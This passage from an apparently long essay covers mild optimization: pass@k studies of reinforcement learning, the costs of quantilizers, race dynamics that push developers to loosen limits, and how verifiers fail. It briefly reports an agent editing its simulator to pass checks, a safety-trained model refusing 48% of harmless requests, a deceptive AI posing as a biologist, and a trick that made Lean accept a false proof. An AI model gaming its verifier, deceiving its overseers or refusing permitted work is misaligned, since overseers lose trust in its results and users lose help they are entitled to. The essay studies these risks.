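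Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n samples, where n is at least k, and counting the c correct ones. The estimate is the probability that a random group of k of these samples includes a correct one, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One correct answer in 256 samples gives an estimated pass@1 of 0.4% and an estimated pass@128 of 50%.

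A model that scores zero on a problem may still be able to solve it. Its true success rate could be as high as 2.3% after 128 failures and no successes, or 0.037% after 8,192, at 95% confidence, according to a formula in *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025).

### Base models catch up at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six mathematics benchmarks. They also tested other models on programming and on mathematics problems with images.

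The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of samples and usually overtook them. On a benchmark called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The table follows a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
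|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps, with little loss in pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, pass@256 ended within about 2 points of the base model's, sometimes above it. Their evidence that training adds little to pass@k at large k is therefore stronger than their evidence that training always lowers it. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

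On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a US competition, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. The programming results followed the same pattern, even though a program that passes a whole test suite is much harder to guess.

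### Why "zero probability" is the wrong limit

There is also a theoretical argument that training can't go beyond the base model, because a KL-regularized policy gives zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under the base model. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, define a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero. They conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback adds no capacity. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), cites a related proof by Davis and Recht that a family of training algorithms makes no progress if the base model can't generate any correct answers.

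Taken literally, this argument rules out almost nothing. Language models turn scores into token probabilities with a function called softmax, which never gives exactly zero. As Wu and colleagues point out, this means every finite text the sampling rules allow has a nonzero probability. By Lv and colleagues' definition, even a model that picks tokens at random has the capacity to answer every question. But if that model had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, making it certain to give one particular 1,000-token answer would take about 11,500 nats.

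When developers restrict sampling, some answers have a probability of exactly zero. At each step, Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Some answers that the unrestricted model could write would therefore never appear, however many samples were drawn. Without such a restriction, the important questions are how improbable a correct answer is and whether the model ever produces one during training.

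### Longer training and larger models

New abilities might appear only after longer training runs. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers published ProRL, a method that extends the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and keeps the training stable with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. They reported that the trained model solved puzzles on which the base model did poorly.

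Wu and colleagues compared ProRL's second version with its base model on 3,404 questions, with at least 1,024 samples per question. Both models solved 2,388 questions and neither solved 793. ProRL alone solved 48, and the base model alone solved 175. Individual tasks varied widely, as these results for ProRL's first version show:

| Task | One attempt: base | One attempt: ProRL | Many attempts: base | Many attempts: ProRL | Number of attempts |
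|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 2,048 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 4,096 |
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 100% | 100% | 8,192 |
| Planning box moves | 2% | 10% | 34.5% | 49.2% | 16,384 |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 40% | 30% | 1,024 |

Whether ProRL learned something new at 20-point graph colouring depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. ProRL solved 88% of the questions on the first try. The base model solved 41% after 1,024 attempts and 76% after 2,048, so it could do the task, but it needed too many attempts to be useful.

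Some of the gains and losses are noise. If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, there is a 47% chance that only one of two separate rounds of 1,024 samples will include a correct answer. This noise is as likely to produce a gain as a loss, so it can't explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one. Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference, because some benchmarks check only the final answer. Training made final answers much less varied, so the trained model had fewer chances to guess correctly.

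Wu and colleagues prove that under an ideal KL-regularized policy with a 0-or-1 reward, pass@k can't fall for any k. The losses in pass@k must therefore come from imperfect training, such as the collapse onto a few answers that Dymetman predicts for small β. The losses also grew with training in a separate run, where pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 86.7% after 30 steps and to 79.7% after 300.

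Many benchmarks are too easy to reveal much new ability in trained models. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note in *MATH-Beyond* that base models already solve nearly all of two popular mathematics benchmarks within 1,024 attempts. They collected 181 school-level competition problems that at least one base model had failed 1,024 times, including 41 that every base model they tried had failed. Several trained models, including ProRL's, did not substantially extend what their base models could solve.

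After reinforcement learning, larger models lose fewer of the questions their base models could solve, but they gain few new ones. Wu and colleagues tested two 14-billion-parameter models and found that one gained 8 questions and lost 23, while the other gained 16 and lost 23. A preliminary comparison for Magistral Medium, which Mistral trained with reinforcement learning alone, suggested the same pattern. No public study makes this comparison for the strongest models of 2026, because it would require sampling their base models, which the leading developers keep private. The results therefore describe open models and fairly short training runs, and much longer training could have different effects.

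### From no successes to almost no failures

Standard training can't learn from a problem that the model always fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why for GRPO. If every answer in a group fails, subtracting the group's average leaves every reward at zero, so training has nothing to reinforce. With 16 answers per group, all of them fail 78% of the time on a problem the model solves 1 time in 64, and 99.8% of the time on one it solves 1 time in 10,000.

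Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a way around this for a family of programming puzzles. They adapted the puzzles from a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented both the programming language and the puzzles, so the model they tested, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, could not have seen either before. A program had to accept only tapes containing a given sequence of colours. The model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

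Training with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise got nowhere. Each training step made 768 attempts, so with a success rate of one in a million, a correct program would appear about once in 1,300 steps. The researchers therefore trained in stages:

1. They first rewarded the share of tests that each program passed. This partial credit gave the model something to learn from, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct.
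2. They then switched to the 0-or-1 reward. For about 450 steps, the share of correct programs stayed below 1%.
3. The success rate then jumped suddenly as the model found a strategy that worked. Further training reinforced it until the model solved practically every puzzle.

Partial credit was useful at the start of training but a poor final objective. At a success rate of 0.01%, a correct program appears about once in 13 steps, which gives the 0-or-1 reward something to reinforce. Switching to that reward also mattered, because a model trained only for partial credit still produced almost no full solutions.

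This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model do something its base model almost never does. But it comes from one family of similar puzzles, and partial credit is unusually easy to give in programming. In separate tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder or combined versions of familiar problems but did worst on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

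Where partial credit isn't available, a stronger teacher model can provide the first successes. Over three rounds, Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem, chose 10 problems just within the model's reach and 10 just beyond it, trained the model on the teacher's solutions to them, and then applied GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

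### Agents that search for information

Training may be able to add more abilities when an agent uses tools, because the agent can act on what it has just found. To give the nationality of a film's director, for example, it must first look up the director and then search for that name. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 search questions, then gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of interaction per attempt.

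On 100 questions that needed one search to build on another, the trained agent solved 81 and the base model 77. They performed almost equally with a single attempt, but the gap widened with more attempts. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in mathematics. Across all 300 test questions, including 100 mathematics problems without tools, the trained agent solved 251 and the base model 243.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do, but the difference is small. On the questions with dependent searches, the trained agent solved five that the base model didn't and failed one that the base model solved. If training made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the trained agent would still occur 11% of the time. A question that the base model failed in all 64 attempts may also be one that it solves once in 100 tries. The widening gap is interesting,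 but a larger test would have to confirm it.

### What the newly solved problems had in common

A trained model may also score better because it presents its answers differently. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, graded a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without requiring the answer format that training rewarded. After a short training run, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when the format was required, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when it was not. The share of answers in the right format rose from 9% to 53%, so most of the apparent improvement came from better formatting.

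They also examined 29 GSM8K problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The wrong answers were the base model's single most probable ones, so they didn't show that it couldn't solve the problems. With repeated sampling, the base model solved 23.5% of the problems on an average attempt, 78% within 8 attempts and all 29 within 64.

Longer training had a larger effect. Du and colleagues found that an apparent plateau came from a shrinking learning rate (the size of each update), so they restarted training at a constant rate for 2,000 steps. Accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The gain is modest but real, though it doesn't show whether the base model could already solve the additional problems.

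These results agree with the survey's conclusion that the effect of training depends on how close the base model is to solving the problem. Training mostly makes the model succeed more often on problems the base model can already solve, and it may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of the base model's ability.

### The results in nats

If the base model solves a problem with probability A, making success certain requires a KL divergence from the base model of at least ln(1/A) nats. For a problem it solves once in 64 attempts, that minimum is about 4.2 nats. Raising the success rate on the same problem to 50% takes at least 1.4 nats, and raising it to 90% takes at least 3.4 nats.

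| Evidence | Base model's success rate | Smallest divergence for certain success |
|---|---|---|
| The 29 GSM8K problems, average rate | 23.5% | 1.4 nats |
| One success in 64 attempts | 1.6% | 4.2 nats |
| One success in 1,024 attempts | 0.1% | 6.9 nats |
| One success in 8,192 attempts | 0.012% | 9.0 nats |
| *MATH-Beyond*: none in 1,024 attempts | Probably below 0.3% | Probably above 5.8 nats |
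| Robot puzzles: none in 12,800 attempts | Probably below 0.023% on average | Probably above 8.4 nats on average |

Much of the improvement from reinforcement learning could therefore fit within a budget of 4 to 7 nats per problem. On new Omni-MATH problems, 450 steps of training raised the success rate to 28%, while the base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. An ideal policy with a budget of about 5.5 nats per problem would solve nearly all of that 69% on the first try. So the trained model was limited less by its base model than by how well training found and reinforced solutions the base model could already produce.

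These figures are minimums because they assume that the verifier makes no mistakes and that training changes nothing except the share of correct answers. The lost coverage shows that real training can also make correct answers to other questions rarer. None of these studies reports its models' actual divergence, so a developer who set a budget of 5.5 nats might get much less improvement than the table allows.

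For the robot puzzles, the table gives only a lower limit, so the true figure could be 9 nats or 90. The model learned one strategy for the whole family of puzzles, but a budget measured per answer counts that strategy every time the model uses it. Partial credit made the strategy easier to find but didn't reduce the divergence from the original model.

A quantilizer loose enough to make a 1-in-8,192 success certain could also make a harmful output 8,192 times as likely. If the base model has never solved a problem, a developer can't calculate this factor before training, and so can't tell whether a quantilizer loose enough to find the solution would still be safe.

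## What mildness costs and why developers loosen it

An agent on a mild setting achieves less for its developer, uses more computation and takes more of people's time. These disadvantages are often modest, and computation is getting cheaper. But a competitor with a looser setting avoids them, so even a small disadvantage can push a developer to loosen its own setting.

### Results, samples and human help

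The results forgone are the highest true value any setting would give minus the true value at the chosen setting. At the help desk, the 0.5-quantilizer had the highest true value, so choosing it forgoes nothing. Plain imitation was too mild and scored 1.70 points lower, while the 0.1-quantilizer was too loose and scored 0.80 lower.

An agent can stop well short of the peak in true reward and still keep most of the gain. Under the best-of-n law that Gao and colleagues fitted, an agent that stops at a quarter of the best divergence keeps 75% of the gain, and one that stops at a tenth keeps 53%. If the peak is at 6 nats, stopping at 1.5 nats also cuts the samples needed per answer from about 1,100 to about 11. But the law describes averages over ordinary questions. On a task that depends on one very rare idea, an agent that stops this early could lose almost the whole gain.

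Sampling takes computation every time someone uses the agent. A quantilizer that keeps drawing until an output passes its threshold needs 1/q draws on average, so at q = 0.01 it generates an average of 100 answers to deliver one. If a rival's model gives equally good results with a single answer, that is a tax of 9,900% by Leike's measure. Milder settings need fewer draws, so the extra computation comes from improving results by selection rather than from mildness itself. A KL-regularized policy avoids this repeated computation because its developer makes the improvement once, during training.

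An agent that abstains when unsure, like the pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose, also takes up people's time. Suppose such an agent had made the 6,502 commits of Bun's rewrite. If it had asked for help with 1% of them, Sumner would have faced about six questions a day for 11 days. At 11%, the rate in the earlier example with three actions, he would have faced 65 a day, and answering them at ten minutes each would have taken almost 11 hours a day.

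### Why a larger model may be the better purchase

The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a natural way to build a quantilizer from a language model. A developer prompts the model to write as a good person attempting the task, samples 1/q answers and keeps the best. This provides log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so each extra bit doubles the number of samples. The last column of the table gives the gain if rewards follow a normal distribution:

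| q | Bits of selection | Samples per answer | Gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 10 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 100 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.37 |
| One in a million | 20 | 1 million | 4.95 |

Going from 1,000 samples to a million takes a thousand times as much compute but raises the gain by less than half. The post concludes that quantilizing probably can't compete with using bigger models and training them for longer.

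Suppose one answer costs 1 cent, so an answer from a 0.01-quantilizer costs $1. A larger model whose ordinary answers are as good as the quantilizer's might cost 10 cents per answer. That saves 90 cents per answer, so an extra $90 million of training would pay for itself after 100 million answers. A developer with few users might still prefer to sample.

The post also expresses doubt that quantilizing makes a generative model safer at a given level of ability. Asking for the work of an unusually capable person already increases the risk, and picking the best of many samples increases it further. The chosen sample might be a great biologist's best work, or the work of a deceptive AI posing as that biologist.

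One commenter replied that quantilizers only have to be safer than other optimizers, not safer than the generative model they sample from. They suit tasks where the base distribution is safe and light filtering is enough. The commenter worried more about training data that was unsafe from the start than about the trade-off between filtering and safety.

The same commenter suggested training a student model on the selected outputs, to avoid drawing many samples for every answer. At q = 0.01, a million training examples would take 100 million samples. Spread over a billion later answers, that adds a tenth of a sample to each, instead of the 99 extra samples needed to quantilize each answer directly. However, the student only approximates the quantilizer, so the cap of 1/q on how much it can multiply an output's probability no longer strictly holds. The commenter's suggestion assumed that someone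 had already solved the safety problem.

Another commenter proposed training a model on examples labelled with their rewards, so a developer could ask for an output in the top 5%. The model's own outputs would then join its training data, and its standard for a good result would drift upwards. The post's author preferred this to asking for superhuman work directly but didn't find it very comforting, since gradual steps could still lead from the level of an average person to a dangerous model.

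### A hundred samples at falling prices

A hundredfold increase in cost is less prohibitive because AI is getting cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, 100 samples cost as much as one did about 22 months earlier (ln 100 / ln 13 = 1.8 years).

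In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025, at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents per question, about 1/750 of the cost.

The speed of the decline is uncertain. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 75-fold a year when a performance level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold at some performance levels. A hundredfold fall could therefore take from eight months to almost four years.

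Falling prices make a mild agent affordable but not competitive, because rivals' prices fall too. If a mild agent needs 100 answers where a rival needs one, it still costs 100 times as much to run. A commenter on the Epoch article says that the price of finished work also includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and predicts that this full price will fall much more slowly. People's time could then become the main cost of an agent that often asks for help.

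### What researchers have measured

Most of the recent measurements of alignment taxes on reasoning models concern a different safety method, training a model to refuse harmful requests. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. When the examples were short, fixed refusals, the share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell by 31 points. When the examples contained long reasoning before the refusal, accuracy fell by only 7 points, but 30.8% of answers were still harmful.

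Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the loss came from training a model on text unlike its own. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before they trained it on them. This reduced the loss greatly for two sets of examples, including the short refusals, and slightly for a third. They also found that reasoning suffered more when the training data moved the model further from its original distribution.

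Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, nearly eliminated the measured loss of reasoning ability. Their method compares each safety update with the direction that would improve reasoning, and removes any part of the update that conflicts with it. It also trains the model on reasoning problems at the same time, which may account for some of the result.

| Source | Model size | Safety training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
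|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Short refusals | 63.4% | 32.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Refusals with long reasoning | 63.4% | 56.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Short refusals | 57.8% | 18.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | The same, in the model's own words | 57.8% | 48.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | STAR-1, an existing method | 65.5% | 61.5% |
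| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | SAVeR² | 65.5% | 64.8% |

Each study used its own set of benchmarks, so the figures are comparable only within a study.

Accuracy also doesn't measure every loss in usefulness. The SAVeR² model in the table refused 48% of harmless requests in tests of excessive refusal, compared with 5% for the original model. Adding harmless requests to the training lowered this to 22% but made the model slightly less safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss of general performance. The SAVeR² model's refusals of harmless requests support that definition, although its accuracy figures are evidence against it.

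None of these experiments varied q, β or a divergence budget, so they don't measure how much usefulness an agent loses by optimizing mildly. Xie and colleagues come closest, and their result suggests that staying near the base distribution reduces the performance lost to refusal training.

Only the earlier comparisons of KL coefficients measure mildness. In those experiments, a penalty lowered performance in some cases and raised it in others, so the effect of mildness on performance depends on the task and the reward.

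### The temptation to loosen

Arbital predicts that a very cautious system would hinder its programmers so much that they might bypass the caution in cases that seemed safe. The system's optimization would then exploit any flaws in their idea of a safe case. Gillen expects developers to be similarly tempted to change a q derived from measured error, but hopes they will be less tempted than if somebody had picked it by hand. A reply to Gillen's post suggests that developers could loosen the limit gradually, through small increases in optimization that each do little damage.

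Some developers of reasoning models have already dropped the KL penalty. This fits the prediction only loosely, because they had used the penalty mainly to keep training stable, not as a safety limit.

Competition also tempts developers to loosen mildness. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can lead to a race to the bottom.

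### Two developers and a slightly smaller q

Suppose two developers, A and B, sell competing agents, both quantilizers with q = 0.1. The base distribution has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, so each agent has a 1% chance in the worst case. The market yields $10 billion a year in profit, which the developers split equally when they use the same q. Halving q improves a developer's agent enough to take $1 billion of that profit from its rival. A disaster caused by either agent would cost each developer $40 billion, its entire value.

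| A's q | B's q | Chance of a disaster | A's expected profit ($ billion) | B's expected profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0% | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 3.0% | 4.81 | 2.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.0% | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 5.9% | 3.63 | 1.63 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 7.8% | 1.86 | 1.86 |

By halving q, A gains $1 billion in profit and adds only about $0.4 billion to its expected losses. B then does better by following, and the same thing happens at the next halving. The developers stop at q = 0.025, because another halving would add more to a developer's expected losses than to its profit. By then they have the same market shares as at the start, less than half the expected profit and about four times the risk. The calculation leaves out everyone else's losses.

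Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a different model of such a race in 2013. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of caution. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its level of caution. If the teams know each other's capabilities and regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster, the leader's level of caution can be only as high as its lead in capability. Complete caution lowers a team's score by 1, so if the leader is ahead by 0.2, its AI has only a 20% chance of being safe.

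In the 2013 model, a large lead makes the race safer because only one team wins. In the example with two companies, though, even a company far ahead can gain customers by making its agents less mild. The 2013 model also implies that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, so openness alone may not slow a race.

A developer who cares only about a good outcome might also loosen its agents' mildness. In a comment under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley imagines a company that expects an 80% chance of success if it develops advanced AI quickly itself, but only 60% if a rival does, so stopping alone would lower the chance of success it expects.

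The same reasoning limits how much caution seems worthwhile. If the company has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of success is 70%. A milder setting that raised the chance of success if it is first to 85% would help only if the company's chance of being first stayed above 40%. The weakness of this argument is that every company can believe it is more careful than its rivals.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

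Companies do sometimes hold back alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Anthropic did this mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

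Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving capabilities.

The delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives, largely because Anthropic's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

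The 14-day wait could matter more. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and that of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

The delay is evidence about unilateral restraint in general. Anthropic didn't set a KL limit, so the delay can't show what a developer would lose by making an agent milder. It does show that a leading company will accept some competitive disadvantage, and that restraint at one stage achieves little if work continues at the others. Mild optimization has the same weakness, because a developer could keep a strict KL limit for each round of training and then add more rounds.

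Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked how outsiders could distinguish a real pause from an ordinary gap between pretraining runs. Outsiders would also need a way to verify a published q or KL coefficient.

### What could hold a setting in place

Both companies in the example would gain from a binding agreement to stay at q = 0.1. For language models, a cap on total divergence from one named reference model would be harder to evade than a fixed β alone, because the same β can allow very different amounts of divergence.

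An auditor with access to both models could check such a cap by sampling the agent's outputs and averaging their log-ratios. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 3 nats, 900 outputs give an estimate with a standard error of 0.1 nats. The sample would have to resemble the agent's real work, and it would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion catastrophe.

This kind of audit requires more access than companies usually give outsiders. Amodei proposes a law that would require leading AI companies to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland supports it. Lifland also agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous training runs and releases, even though this would involve disputed judgements.

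Liability would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies that fail to take reasonable care should remain liable even if they comply with AI laws. Amodei also thinks liability alone can't ensure safety, and Mowshowitz agrees because the incentives are misaligned.

The two-developer example illustrates one reason. The first halving of q would be unprofitable only if a disaster cost the developer that caused it about $100 billion, and no court can collect that much from a company worth $40 billion.

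Reputation may also help. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's new recruits tell the companies they turned down that one of its safety practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but considers Anthropic's own standard badly inadequate. Recruits would also need to know a company's optimization settings to reward it for mild ones.

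Even without outside pressure, developers who measure true quality as well as the proxy reward have a commercial reason to stop near the point where true quality peaks, because optimizing further makes their product worse. However, this incentive only protects against harm that appears in ordinary testing. It also weakens as reward models improve, because quality then peaks at a higher divergence. Developers can loosen the limit further before quality falls, but a rare disaster could become more likely as they do.

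## Optimizing hard only where results can be checked

A developer can let an agent optimize harder on some tasks than on others. If a task has a trustworthy verifier, a procedure that checks whether an output meets a stated criterion, the agent could search without limit on that task and stay close to its base distribution everywhere else. In the earlier example, an agent with a mild limit on every step had almost no chance of finishing a project with 127 certain steps and one brilliant idea. If that idea is a theorem whose proof a computer can check, the developer can lift the limit for that step and keep it for the other 127.

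In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) gives the usual argument for trusting proof checkers with this job. A language model may produce nonsense, but the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is also a small program, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than they can examine the model. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code without one.

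The argument requires a verifier that hardly ever accepts a wrong answer, and the rarer right answers are, the lower the verifier's rate of false acceptances must be.

### When one wrong answer in 10,000 gets through

Suppose one candidate in a million is right, and the verifier accepts every right candidate and one in 10,000 wrong ones. Out of a million candidates, it accepts one right answer and about 100 wrong ones, so about 1% of the accepted candidates are right. A longer search doesn't raise that share, because out of ten million candidates the verifier accepts ten right answers and about 1,000 wrong ones.

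If p is the share of candidates that are right and f is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, the share of accepted candidates that are right is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

| Wrong candidates accepted | 1 in 100 right | 1 in 10,000 right | 1 in a million right | 1 in a billion right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 50% | 1% | 0.001% |
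| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | Almost 100% | 99.999% | 99.9% | 50% |

A verifier that works well on easy problems can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones. If only one candidate in a million is right, the verifier must accept no more than about one in every 100 million wrong candidates for 99% of its accepted answers to be right.

Keeping only the accepted candidates is the same as using a quantilizer with a q of about 1/9,900. It makes every accepted candidate about 9,900 times as likely, whether it is right or wrong. Training against the verifier has the same problem, and a model that learns to give only one accepted answer would probably give a wrong one.

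The error rate of one in 10,000 is also for candidates from the base distribution. An agent that learns the verifier's weaknesses will produce more candidates that exploit them, so the error rate rises during training.

### Whether a second check helps

An obvious remedy is to check each answer more than once. If two checks each accept one wrong candidate in 10,000 and their errors are independent, only one in 100 million passes both. But some wrong candidates may exploit a flaw that all the checks share. The last column assumes that one in ten of the verifier's errors is of this kind:

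| Number of checks | Share right, independent errors | Share right, one error in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 99% | 9% |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 9% |

Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about which column is closer to real life. One saw little difference between a world where 1% of plans are good and a world where only one in ten billion is. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection in the first world and 33 in the second, and the commenter argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad can train an optimizer to find the good ones.

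The reply was that any test for harmful plans will sometimes pass a harmful plan. If a test passes one in a million harmful plans and 1% of all plans are good, about 10,000 good plans pass for each harmful one. With the same test, if only one plan in 10⁵⁰ is good, 10⁴⁴ harmful plans pass for each good one.

The reply was that this reasoning would limit a test that fails once in 128 to 7 bits of selection, whereas people get much further by double-checking and combining sources of information. The critic agreed that this reduces errors but pointed out that the errors aren't independent. In complicated domains, the number of checks needed grows more than proportionally, and people probably also need more kinds of check.

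They also disagreed about how much time the judging would take. If judging a plan takes ten hours and one plan in 100 million deserves approval, finding the first good one takes over 100,000 years. The optimist suggested ranking bad plans against each other, marking which part of a plan is bad, and training a model to imitate the judges. This makes the search much faster, but the model inherits any mistake that all the judges make, and extra checks can't remove those mistakes.

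### Proof checkers, test suites and simulators

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Test suite | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | All other inputs, and anything the tests don't measure |
| Simulator | The design works in the simulated world | How the simulated world differs from the real one |

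Proof checkers come closest to the ideal of fully checkable results. The core of a checker such as Lean, called the kernel, accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones, but the kernel is surrounded by much more software. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to mark a very short false proof of the theorem as correct. When a program tried to read one byte at a position far beyond the end of a text, Lean's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could then be used to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

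The trick used an optional feature that trusts Lean's compiler, not a flaw in the kernel, and anyone who asks Lean to list the proof's axioms will see an extra one. Claude formalized the real proof in 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic reports that the same check shows only Lean's three standard axioms for this proof, and that a separate tool confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

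Verified software also runs on unverified software. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression program zlib with random inputs. The tests revealed a buffer overflow, a serious memory error, in the Lean runtime, which the program needs to run.

A test suite's error rate depends on how many tests it has and what they cover. Suppose a faulty program gives wrong results on 1% of inputs. It passes 1,000 random tests about once in 23,000 tries. If programs like this are 100,000 times as common as correct ones, about four faulty programs pass for every correct one. Another 1,000 random tests would cut this to about one faulty program for every 5,400 correct ones. But more tests of the same kind won't catch a program that fails only on inputs they never include.

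Simulators mostly make errors of this shared kind, because a simulator repeats the same mistakes every time it runs. When Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s, some exploited bugs in the physics to move in ways no real animal could. The agent in the earlier power-grid example went further and edited the simulator, so a developer who wants to search hard has to put the verifier where the agent can't change it.

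### The invariant subspace counterexample

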